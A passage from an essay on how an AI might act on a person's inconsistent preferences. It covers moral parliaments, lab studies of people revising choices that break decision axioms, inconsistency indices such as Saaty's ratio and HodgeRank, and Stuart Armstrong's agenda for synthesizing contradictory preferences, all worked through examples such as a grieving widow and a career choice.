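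The AI could try to avoid the problem by giving every member the same scale, such as by dividing each member's numbers by that member's largest stake. With the original table, the treatment would then score 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3 and selling the house would score −0.2 + 1 − 0.67 = 0.13, so the house would be sold and the widow would keep her grief. Each method is fair to the members in some sense, but neither proposal passes under separate votes, both pass when the original numbers are added, and only the sale passes with equal scales.

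Economists and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of two people's preferences, and Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge in a note that comparing one person's preferences at different times raises the same doubts. Although one person's possible selves share a body and a childhood, selves who have developed separately for decades no longer share a way of measuring how much things matter. Bykvist has a fair point that we make rough comparisons between people all the time. An AI could probably tell that a self who would be desperate without the treatment has more at stake than one who mildly dislikes the idea. It would be much less reliable when the vote is close, as it is likely to be in a divided person's parliament.

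Voting can also create a contradiction where none of the selves has one. Suppose the parliament must choose between the full treatment, the partial treatment and no treatment. One self ranks them in that order. A second prefers the partial treatment, then none, then the full one. A third prefers none, then the full treatment, then the partial one. Two of the three selves prefer the full treatment to the partial one, two prefer the partial one to none, and two prefer none to the full treatment, so the parliament's preferences are cyclic.

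Muehlhauser and Williamson can accept some of these faults because they need Personal CEV to give an AI reasonably accurate evidence about what a person values, not to define what is good for that person. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That is reasonable, but it supports telling the widow about the vote more strongly than it supports treating her because of it. They also mention that a badly chosen parliament might consist mostly of selves who had gone mad, and that detailed simulations of people might have moral claims of their own.

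The model is least helpful when the advisors are themselves torn. It was a response to disagreement between advisors, and it assumes that each of them can vote. If every well-informed version of the widow both wants relief and wants to keep her grief, there will be no clear votes to count.

### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Psychologists and economists have tested a modest form of reflection by showing people that their choices break a rule of consistent choice and seeing whether they revise those choices. Under the most disputed rule, independence, a preference between two gambles shouldn't change when the same chance of the same outcome is mixed into both. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people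 often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This pattern violates independence, because the second choice differs from the first only in that both options have an 89% chance of nothing in place of an 89% chance of $1 million.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for the independence axiom and found that violations persisted. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), two larger studies by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 and 2025 confirmed and extended the result. Many researchers concluded that people who violated the axiom did so deliberately.

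Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, challenged that conclusion in an experiment with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each of six rules, participants first decided whether to let the experimenters apply the rule for them or to make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each rule, while only about 10% accepted deliberately absurd opposites of the rules. The participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which the experimenters had picked because people often choose inconsistently between them. Finally, the experimenters showed them every case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could affect their pay.

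There were 468 violations. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the inconsistency standing in 37%. The results varied a great deal between rules:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
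| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

(The second rule says that someone who picks one lottery from three should still pick it when one of the others is no longer available. In the remaining cases, participants made other changes, some of which left them inconsistent in a new way.)

An online version with 500 participants tested independence again. In 471 violations, people changed their choices 31% of the time, gave up the rule 24% of the time and left the inconsistency unresolved 40% of the time. But people who had accepted the opposite of independence also changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. Some of the apparent respect for independence may therefore be a willingness to go along with whatever rule they are shown.

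Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data, weighting participants more evenly. They found that people corrected their choices more often to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. In March 2025 they also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who accepted the rule and broke it changed, on average, 21% of the choices that broke it to fit, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference supports the idea that some violations are mistakes, but participants did not change most of the violating choices to fit the rule.

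People still seem to become more consistent when the imagined stakes are larger. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, showed them their inconsistencies and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules.

It is harder to say why inconsistencies remain. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, or that the rule may be too complicated for them to recognize their own violations. An idealized person would recognize their violations however complicated the rule was, so extrapolation would remove the conflict if complexity is the cause, but not if people reject independence. Tiredness may also contribute. In another version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants paid $1 to make a choice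 for themselves, and they left 33% of inconsistencies unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

Consistency after reflection also has more than one possible explanation. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main kinds of experiment involve some teaching or preaching. Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the rules in the abstract before anyone had broken them, and other researchers argued for a rule directly. In the online study, participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices 36% of the time and gave up independence 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and gave up independence 30% of the time. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that more reflective people always settle a conflict in favor of the rule.

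### From lotteries to commitments

These experiments bear most directly on cyclic preferences. If people usually change their choices when they learn that their preferences form a cycle, then Jay, who has cyclic preferences among three jobs, might do the same. An AI should show him the cycle before treating it as a lasting feature of his will. But Jay may have reasons for all three preferences, whereas a participant choosing between small lotteries may have been careless about one.

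The experiments provide much less evidence about gaps. Participants had to choose a lottery each time, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their design can't identify indifference. It can't identify incomparability either. A participant who had no preference between certain lotteries might have picked among them arbitrarily and violated transitivity by accident. She would then have had no inner conflict to resolve when she changed one of those picks.

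Participants who switched lotteries also gave up only a chance of a few dollars, and probably forgot about it by the evening. The widow would have to give up either her relief or something she regards as part of her marriage. People might hold on to such commitments much more firmly than to a choice of lottery, but they might also think about them for years and resolve conflicts that a tired student would leave unresolved. An hour-long laboratory experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

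The participants' conflict also differed from the widow's because they had broken a rule they had already accepted. That rule determined what would count as putting things right. The widow has accepted no rule for weighing relief against loyalty, so an AI can show her both wishes side by side, as the experimenters did with the lotteries, and she may still find nothing to correct.

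## Measuring and repairing inconsistent preferences

When a conflict survives reflection, an AI's builders can still try to repair it by replacing the person's inconsistent preferences with the closest consistent set. Decision analysts and economists have devised many ways to do this, along with measures of how inconsistent a person's preferences are. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gave no number for the level of muddle at which an AI should stop, and such a measure might provide one.

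Suppose Nadia can train for a career in architecture (A), banking (B) or cooking (C). She prefers A to B with a strength of 2, because the work interests her far more. She prefers B to C with a strength of 1, because of the pay. She prefers C to A with a strength of 1, because she could start earning in months rather than years. She has thought about all three preferences and stands by them. They form a cycle, so every ranking of the careers goes against at least one of her preferences.

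### Saaty's consistency ratio

In the 1970s Thomas Saaty created the analytic hierarchy process, in which a judge compares options two at a time and states how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If the judge rates option i as a_ij times as good as option j, the judgments are consistent when a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for any three options. A judge who finds A four times as good as B, and B twice as good as C, should therefore find A eight times as good as C.

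To use this method, we have to turn Nadia's strengths into ratios. Suppose a strength of s means "2^s times as good". Her judgments are then:

| | compared with A | compared with B | compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Saaty's measure uses the largest eigenvalue of this table, λ, a standard quantity in matrix algebra. He proved that λ equals the number of options, n, when the judgments are consistent and is larger than n when they aren't. With three options,

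λ = 1 + r^(1/3) + r^(−1/3),

where r is the indirect comparison of A with C divided by the direct one. Going through B, A should be 4 × 2 = 8 times as good as C, but Nadia finds it only half as good. So r = 8 ÷ 1/2 = 16, and λ is about 3.92. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, set out how Saaty turned λ into a score:

consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1) = 0.92/2 ≈ 0.46

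consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index = 0.46/0.58 ≈ 0.79

The random index is the average consistency index of randomly generated tables. For three options, it is 0.58. Nadia is therefore about 79% as inconsistent as random answers are on average. Saaty's usual limit is a ratio of 0.10, and judges who exceed it should reconsider their answers.

In *Decision-Making with the AHP*, Saaty (2001) illustrates this with a family comparing eight criteria for buying a house. The family first judges the neighborhood to be 6 times as important as the condition of the house, and its judgments have a consistency ratio of 0.17. Calculation shows that this judgment is the furthest out of line with the others, and that the judgments would be more consistent if condition were about twice as important as neighborhood. With that change, the ratio falls to 0.083. Saaty wanted people to revise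 a judgment only as far as they could justify. Still, a family told which answer would be more consistent may just go along with it, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seem to have done.

For Nadia, the calculation has nothing to identify. Each of her judgments differs by the same factor, 16, from what the other two imply, so none of them looks like a slip. Bozóki (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, studies how to get under a limit by changing only a few judgments. Nadia needs to change only one, but it could be any of the three:

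- If she decides that A is 3 times as good as C, her ratio falls to 0.09 and A comes first.
- If she decides that C is 3 times as good as B, her ratio falls to 0.09 and C comes first.
- If she decides that B is twice as good as A, her ratio falls to 0.05 and B comes first.

Saaty also advised judges to put off the decision and learn more if they cannot get under the limit with judgments they can justify. He thought a list of priorities was meaningless when the judgments behind it were very inconsistent, although a calculation can always produce one. This advice is close to a rule for holding back. But it assumes that there is more to learn, and an AI that acts on extrapolated wishes is supposed to have learned it already.

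### What the ratio does not detect

A high ratio doesn't always mean someone is in conflict. Suppose Omar finds A 3 times as good as B, B 3 times as good as C, and A only twice as good as C. He ranks A first, B second and C third. His ratio is 0.22, more than double the limit of 0.10, because his first two answers imply that A is 9 times as good as C, not twice. An AI that held back from everyone above the limit would hold back from Omar for no good reason.

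The measure also can't detect the widow's conflict. If she compares only treatment with no treatment, her table contains one judgment and its reciprocal. Two options can't form a cycle, so λ is always 2 and her consistency index is always 0, however torn she is. Any method that records a single number for each pair can detect a cycle, but not that someone wants and rejects the same thing, or that she will want whichever option she didn't get.

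Missing judgments cause a different problem. Ágoston and Csató (2025), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, fill them in with the values that make the whole table least inconsistent. Suppose Nadia takes back her preference for C over A and says she can't compare them. The procedure would enter 8 for A over C, the only value that fits her other two judgments perfectly. That is a reasonable guess if nobody asked her about this pair. But if she was asked and found the two careers incomparable, the procedure replaces her answer with a strong preference and scores her table as perfectly consistent.

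### Scores that fit as closely as possible

Another kind of repair looks for scores that come as close as possible to what the person said. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method of this kind, now called HodgeRank, mainly for combining many people's ratings of things like films. They noted that a single person who judges by several criteria can have cyclic preferences too. For Nadia, the method chooses scores s_A, s_B and s_C that minimize

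(2 − (s_A − s_B))² + (1 − (s_B − s_C))² + (1 − (s_C − s_A))².

When a person has compared every pair, the repaired ranking is simple to calculate. Each option's score is the total strength of its wins minus the total strength of its losses, divided by the number of options. Architecture (A) scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, cooking (C) scores (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and banking (B) scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The repaired ranking is architecture, cooking, banking.

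| Preference | Strength stated | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

The squares of the stated strengths add up to 6. The scores account for 1/9 of that total (2/3), and the remaining 8/9 (16/3) is a pure cycle with the same strength at every step. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They hold that when it is large, the data have no reasonable overall ranking.

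Nadia's result therefore comes with a strong warning against using it. A builder who ignored the warning and kept only the ranking would violate two of her three preferences, although other rankings violate only one. Keeping the scores would be better, because the small differences between them show that the ranking has little support.

Nadia's answers are somewhat less inconsistent than average random answers by Saaty's ratio, which is 0.79 for her, but more inconsistent than chance by the cyclic share. If we drew three strengths at random, with each direction equally likely, a third of their squared strength would be cyclic on average, and Nadia's share is 8/9. The measures differ because random answers on Saaty's scale include many extreme ratios, such as 7 or 9, while hers are mild, and the cyclic share doesn't depend on the overall strength of her preferences. If a strength of 1 meant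 "1.25 times as good" instead of "twice as good", her ratio would be 0.08 and she would pass Saaty's test, but her cyclic share would still be 8/9. It makes sense for a measure to take strength into account, since a mild cycle may do her little harm, but then a low ratio doesn't show that there is a ranking for the AI to follow.

The outcome also depends on what "close" means. Jiang and colleagues consider minimizing the plain gaps instead of their squares, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. All six possible rankings then tie for Nadia. The differences in scores cancel out around the cycle, so the three gaps always add up to 4, and small enough scores in any order do equally well.

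Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, compares HodgeRank with Saaty's way of deriving priorities and with a third method, which is related to minimizing the largest single gap. All three give the same ranking when there are three options, so Saaty's method would also rank Nadia's careers A, C, B. Tran proves that with four or more options, for any two of the methods and any two rankings, some set of comparisons produces the first ranking under one method and the second under the other. In one of Tran's examples, HodgeRank and Saaty's method rank the third of four options highest, while the remaining method ranks the first option highest. The preferences in that example contain a cycle, yet their consistency index is only 0.07. So a person can pass the usual consistency test and still get a different best option from a different method.

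### Reversing as little as possible

An AI could look for the ranking that reverses the fewest of Nadia's preferences, or the weakest ones, instead of calculating scores. There are only six rankings to check. The last two columns of this table count swaps, which economists use to measure how badly a ranking fits her choices.

| Ranking | Preferences reversed | Strength reversed | Swaps, three pairwise choices | Swaps, adding a choice of A from all three |
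|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Three rankings each reverse only one preference. If strength matters, the ranking that puts banking first is worse than the other two because it reverses her strongest preference. The other two tie, and her answers don't determine whether architecture or cooking should come first. HodgeRank's order, A, C, B, is not among the best whether reversals are simply counted or weighted by strength.

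Finding the fewest reversals also becomes impractical with many options, since 20 careers have more than two quintillion possible rankings. A computer can easily find the least-squares scores, which Jiang and colleagues count as an advantage of their method. This ease of computation is a good practical reason to use HodgeRank, but it doesn't make the ranking A, C, B any more faithful to Nadia's preferences.

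Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, work from a person's choices instead of stated strengths. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one the person chose. Each of these would have to swap places with the chosen option for the choice to fit the ranking. The swaps index is the average number of swaps per choice, under the ranking that needs the fewest:

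I = min over rankings P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in menu M that P places above a),

where f(M, a) is the share of all choices in which the person chose a from M. Picking one's third favorite from a menu therefore counts as a worse departure than picking one's second favorite.

If an AI sees Nadia make each pairwise choice once, three rankings tie with an index of 1/3. If she then chooses architecture when all three careers are open, that one extra choice breaks the tie, because the ranking A, B, C needs one swap in four choices, for an index of 1/4, and every other ranking needs at least two. If she had chosen cooking that day, cooking would have ranked first on the same index.

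Apesteguia and Ballester show that the method finds a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that include both. They also show that this condition holds in several standard models in which people have a true ranking but make mistakes, for instance through inattention. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers choosing what to buy, and find that only some models of interest satisfy the condition.

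Nadia's four choices violate the theorem's condition. When architecture and cooking were both available, she chose each of them once, so neither order of the two meets the condition. The theorem therefore gives an AI no reason to think that A, B, C is her true ranking. She may not have a true ranking for the method to approximate.

### Leaving some options unranked

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, and leaves any gaps in the ranking unfilled. One of its examples has the same pattern as Nadia's choices. Under this rule, her pairwise choices alone still produce a cycle. Once she has also chosen A from all three, A and C become unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. A stays above B, and B above C.

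If a person's preferences form a cycle, with each option ranked above the next, offering her all of those options at once will always break the cycle. Whichever one she chooses, the option ranked above it was also available, so that option can't be ranked above her choice. This guarantee requires knowing what she would choose from every menu, including the full one.

For Jay, treating a cycle as a gap meant giving up two preferences instead of one. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this extra loss by not requiring transitivity. They can keep Nadia's preferences for A over B and B over C without concluding anything about A and C. When all three careers are open, architecture is the only one that no other career beats. But if banking is no longer available, nothing beats cooking either, so an AI has no basis for choosing between architecture and cooking.

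Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule is the most discerning one that never classes as a mistake something the person picked from the menu at hand. It therefore can't settle conflicts between choices made at different times. Suppose the widow agrees to treatment on six mornings out of ten and refuses on the other four. Their rule leaves the two options unranked. The swaps index ranks treatment first, with a value of 0.4, where the maximum for two options is 0.5. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more cautious conclusions when the index is high, so they wouldn't necessarily tell an AI to treat her.

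The two approaches can rank the same pair of options in opposite orders. In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, an AI sees 100 of Nadia's choices. She chooses A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, C over A once, and B once when all three are available. The swaps index ranks A above B and B above C, and so places A above C. Bernheim and Rangel's rule places C above A, because she never chose A when C was available. The swaps index is right to discount her one choice of C over A if it was a slip. But if her preferences are really cyclic, that choice is the only direct evidence of how she compares A with C, and discounting it overrules her preference for C.

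Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the opposite weakness, because one careless choice can undo a comparison that many careful choices support. They therefore let an analyst exclude some choices, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated, if the analyst justifies the exclusion. Deciding which choices to exclude can involve much of the same judgment as repairing inconsistent preferences.

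### What could justify a limit

*An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) observes that without a limit on inconsistency, people can't tell when to revise their judgments and when to accept them. An AI deciding whether to withhold would have the same difficulty. Saaty's 0.10 is the best-known limit, but its justification is weak. Obata and Shiraishi write that it had no theoretical basis when he proposed it. According to Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for decision software, Saaty reasoned that people should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, but need some inconsistency to learn new things. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) concedes that a sharp cutoff is strange for a vague idea like "large inconsistency", but accepts the rule as an established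 standard.

*Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) reports a limit of 1/3 for another index, by Waldemar Koczkodaj. With three options, one computes this index by dividing the smaller of the direct and indirect comparisons by the larger and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose someone finds A twice as good as B and B twice as good as C, but A only twice as good as C. Her answers pass Saaty's test with a ratio of 0.05 but fail Koczkodaj's with a score of 0.5.

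Comparing people's answers with random ones makes sense if the worry is that they weren't paying attention. Ágoston and Csató checked every possible set of answers about four options with two of the six comparisons missing, and found that about 15% or 16% passed the 10% rule, depending on which comparisons were missing. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) suggests adjusting the limit to the size of a group, so that the expected number of members who would pass by answering at random is below one. This doesn't help an AI that serves one person, because the expected number is then below one for any limit that some random answers would fail. Nadia also didn't answer at random. An AI could use such a limit to decide whether to ask her again, but not to decide what to do when she gives the same answers.

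Any limit also has to apply to the right options. Suppose Nadia considers three more careers that she likes equally little, and finds architecture, banking and cooking each 8 times as good as any of them. Her original cycle hasn't changed, but her ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.09, which is within the limit. Obata and Shiraishi raise the question of whether one limit can mean the same thing for different numbers of options. An AI would do better to measure conflict only among the options at stake, which fits Yudkowsky's idea that muddle is specific to a domain. It could then cross the three unattractive careers off Nadia's list without resolving her cycle. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar case where gourmets can't agree on how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles but nearly all prefer them to hamburgers.

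The consequences of a mistake would be a better basis for a limit than random answers. Let h be the harm to Nadia if the AI acts and shouldn't have, d the loss to her if it withholds and should have acted, and p the probability that acting is right for her. Acting is then worthwhile if

p × d > (1 − p) × h, or p > h/(h + d).

If a mistaken enrollment would be four times as bad as a needless delay, the AI should be more than 80% confident before it enrolls her. It would need much less confidence to choose a pizza topping. To turn this into a limit on an index, researchers would have to find out how often people with a given score were later glad that someone had acted on their repaired preferences. The 10% rule doesn't rest on such evidence. The evidence would also be hard to interpret, because Nadia might come to prefer whichever career the AI chose, like the philosopher who could be happy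 in Oxford or as a fiddler in Sweden.

An AI could avoid choosing a number by acting only where different repairs agree. Least squares and the weakest-reversal rankings all place architecture above banking, and so does Bernheim and Rangel's rule once Nadia has chosen architecture from all three. The AI could stop looking for banking jobs for her as long as architecture remained open, and take no side between architecture and cooking. But its builders would still have to decide which repairs to compare. If they included the version of HodgeRank that minimizes plain gaps, under which all six rankings tie, the AI couldn't rule out banking. They could also let Nadia's meta-preferences guide the repair, which none of these methods does.

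## Armstrong's synthesis of contradictory preferences

Numerical repairs take no account of what Nadia thinks of her own preferences. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda that uses people's opinions of their own preferences to help settle conflicts between those preferences. It is the fullest proposal for turning one person's contradictory wishes into a utility function that an AI could act on. He estimated a roughly 10% chance that the agenda would lead to a safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be useful to other approaches.

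In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview about his agenda, Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thought only the last was hard to deal with, where people have no preference because they have never considered the situation.

### From mental models to weights

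Armstrong and a co-author proved that behavior alone doesn't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it, so an AI can't read people's preferences straight from their behavior. Someone who keeps eating cake may like cake and be choosing well, or may hate it and be choosing as badly as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even a bias toward simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second possibility.

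Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models, where they imagine a situation and judge one outcome better than another. Someone who wants a friend to join her at the cinema, for example, imagines the film, herself, and the friend either there or absent, without considering the rest of the universe. Armstrong calls such a judgment a partial preference.

People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any moment. An AI can draw out more with one-step hypotheticals, which are brief descriptions of imagined situations. They have to be brief because a long description could create a new preference. Some questions require more than one simple judgment. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Anyone deciding this will probably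 reason through several considerations, so the answer combines several partial preferences.

Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels about it. The AI also corrects false beliefs. If a woman wants to date someone only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy and respected, the AI keeps her preferences for happiness and respect and steers her away from the date. But Armstrong doesn't use the wishes she would have after long reflection and growth, because he thinks those circumstances are too far from her normal life. Those wishes count only if she wants her preferences to be more like those of her idealized self. His synthesis therefore starts closer to the actual person than Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

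### A robot with conflicting preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes. The robot prefers a rube to be in the rube bin rather than the blegg bin, in the rube bin rather than on the floor, and on the floor rather than in the blegg bin. Suppose these preferences have weights of 10, 4 and 3, respectively. They rank the three places consistently, but their weights conflict, because the last two imply that the rube bin is better than the blegg bin by 4 + 3 = 7, not by 10.

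Under the rule in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, each weight is the distance that a preference tries to put between two outcomes. The AI looks for the utility function that comes closest to all these distances. Let R be the utility of a rube in the rube bin and B its utility in the blegg bin, with the floor at 0. The AI minimizes

(10 − (R − B))² + (4 − R)² + (3 + B)².

The answer is R = 5 and B = −4. The distances are now 9, 5 and 4, each of which differs by 1 from the original preference.

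This is the same least-squares method that ranked Nadia's careers in the order architecture, cooking, banking. But Armstrong's weights also measure how important it is to respect a preference. If we multiply each squared gap by its weight, the method adjusts strong preferences less than weak ones. It now adjusts the robot's strongest preference by only 0.44, and the other two by 1.10 and 1.46.

Meta-preferences then change the weights, and the AI repeats the calculation. The robot wants its preferences about rubes and bleggs to mirror each other. Suppose it prefers the right bin to the wrong one with a weight of 10 for rubes and 9 for bleggs. If this meta-preference has a weight of 0.4, those weights become 9.6 and 9.4, and if it has a weight of 0.5 or more, they become equal. The robot also wants only preferences that involve bins to matter. This wish removes its preferences about the conveyor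 belt if it weighs at least as much as each of them.

The same steps can settle Nadia's cycle if she no longer stands by all three of her preferences. Her earlier strengths serve as weights: 2 for architecture (A) over banking (B), and 1 each for banking over cooking (C) and cooking over architecture. Suppose she decides that her wish to start earning sooner, which favors cooking over architecture, is mere impatience, and she wishes it influenced her less. The result depends on how far this wish lowers the weight:

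| Weight of C over A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | A, then B and C tied |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | −0.43 | −0.84 | A, B, C |

With the weight at 0.25, the ranking keeps the two preferences she still stands by and reverses only the one she would like to lose. An AI that acted on this ranking would have a better justification than closeness to her original answers, because she supplied the reason for the change. Armstrong lets a rejected desire keep some influence, whereas Frankfurt gave it no place. Armstrong thought a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behavior shouldn't overrule a strong love for a particular person.

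### Adding wishes or protecting the weakest

The method has to put different preferences on a common scale before combining them. In the interview, Armstrong said he was scoring each preference's best possible outcome as 1 and its average outcome as 0, then multiplying by the preference's weight. He admitted that he hadn't found a way to do this that had all the properties one would want.

By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. He thinks preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so he combines them with a smoothed version of the minimum. The lowest score then matters most, and the person doesn't lose too much of anything.

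This choice could decide the widow's case. Suppose that, after scaling and weighting, her options score as follows:

| | Relief | Loyalty | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Partial treatment | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| No treatment | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Adding the two preferences favors the full treatment, while taking their minimum favors the partial one. Her loyalty is plainly part of who she wants to be, but her wish for relief may just be a wish to suffer less. If she has no view about how to combine them, the AI has to rely on Armstrong's defaults.

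### Why Armstrong aims for an adequate result

Armstrong says that he constructs a person's preferences rather than discovering them. Counting judgments in mental models as preferences is already a choice, and he thinks nothing in the world forces anyone to make it. People also form different preferences depending on the order in which they learn things, and even philosophers hold meta-preferences that contradict each other. Any method therefore has to make many choices, and he tries to make his explicit.

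Armstrong prefers an adequate result, one that avoids disaster and stays fairly close to where the person started. He doesn't settle for a set of preferences that merely endorses itself, because very simple preferences can easily do that. To illustrate the danger, he imagined a version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate. This man comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people because they damage mountains. He would approve of each step, but the original Armstrong would be appalled by the outcome.

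He also expects an adequate method to tolerate small errors. Suppose someone is torn between maximizing the total happiness of future people and maximizing the average. An AI that weighted these aims 45 to 55 might create a very different world from one that weighted them 55 to 45. But the person has no firm opinion about the exact split, so if one world is acceptable to them, the other should be too.

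That reasoning works best when there are many possible compromises. If the widow's only options are the full treatment or none, a small change in the weights can reverse the decision, and she will object either way. Armstrong could still call both results adequate, since neither is a disaster. But then the synthesis shows only that treating her would be tolerable, which is a weaker reason to treat her than her wanting it.

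### Nothing left to check against

A commenter on the agenda pointed out that once a builder has chosen a model of the person and a method of learning her values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. The commenter thought an AI should instead try to model people as they want to be modeled. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesizing preferences rather than learning them.

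The same problem affects a more practical criticism. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is sympathetic to the project but compares its view to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use a lot of computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human insight. Armstrong answered a similar question in the Future of Life Institute interview. He said that in games or image recognition, researchers know what success looks like and can test whether a hand-made rule helps. They have no ideal version of a person's values to compare against, so they can't learn from more data how much to simplify.

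Builders can still check a synthesis in two ways. First, it has gone wrong if it strongly contradicts what the person wanted at the start, except where she was mistaken about the facts. Second, they can test the method in simple artificial settings and see whether the results surprise them. These checks could expose a disastrous synthesis, but they are much less useful for choosing between two moderate ones. For example, what the widow wanted at the start contradicts both treating her and leaving her alone, so the first check doesn't help choose between them.

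### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar debate about people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. One response, called preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that its supporters assume this inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

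One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given one wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. One-step hypotheticals could have the same weakness, since a person's answer may depend on when the AI asks.

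Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If several companies offer a household the same electricity, it is fair to assume that the household wants to pay less. That ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but there is no such ranking of mugs and money.

Armstrong doesn't need an inner rational agent, because he claims to build consistent preferences rather than uncover them. But this makes it harder to say why the result should have authority over the person. Suppose one student would give both answers about the mug, and a synthesis with equal weights values it at $5.12. An AI that used this figure would sell her mug for $6, even though she, as its owner, would refuse the offer. If an inner agent had valued the mug at $5.12, the sale would serve her real preference. Without such an agent, the AI needs some other reason to use the average, such as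 her agreement that averaging is fair.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This suits Armstrong's project, but a person's attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. Structural rationality doesn't determine, for instance, which preference in her original cycle Nadia should reverse.

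The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose endorsement of purification was one of the critics' main targets, also disputed their argument. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had described.

### Filling a gap or leaving it open

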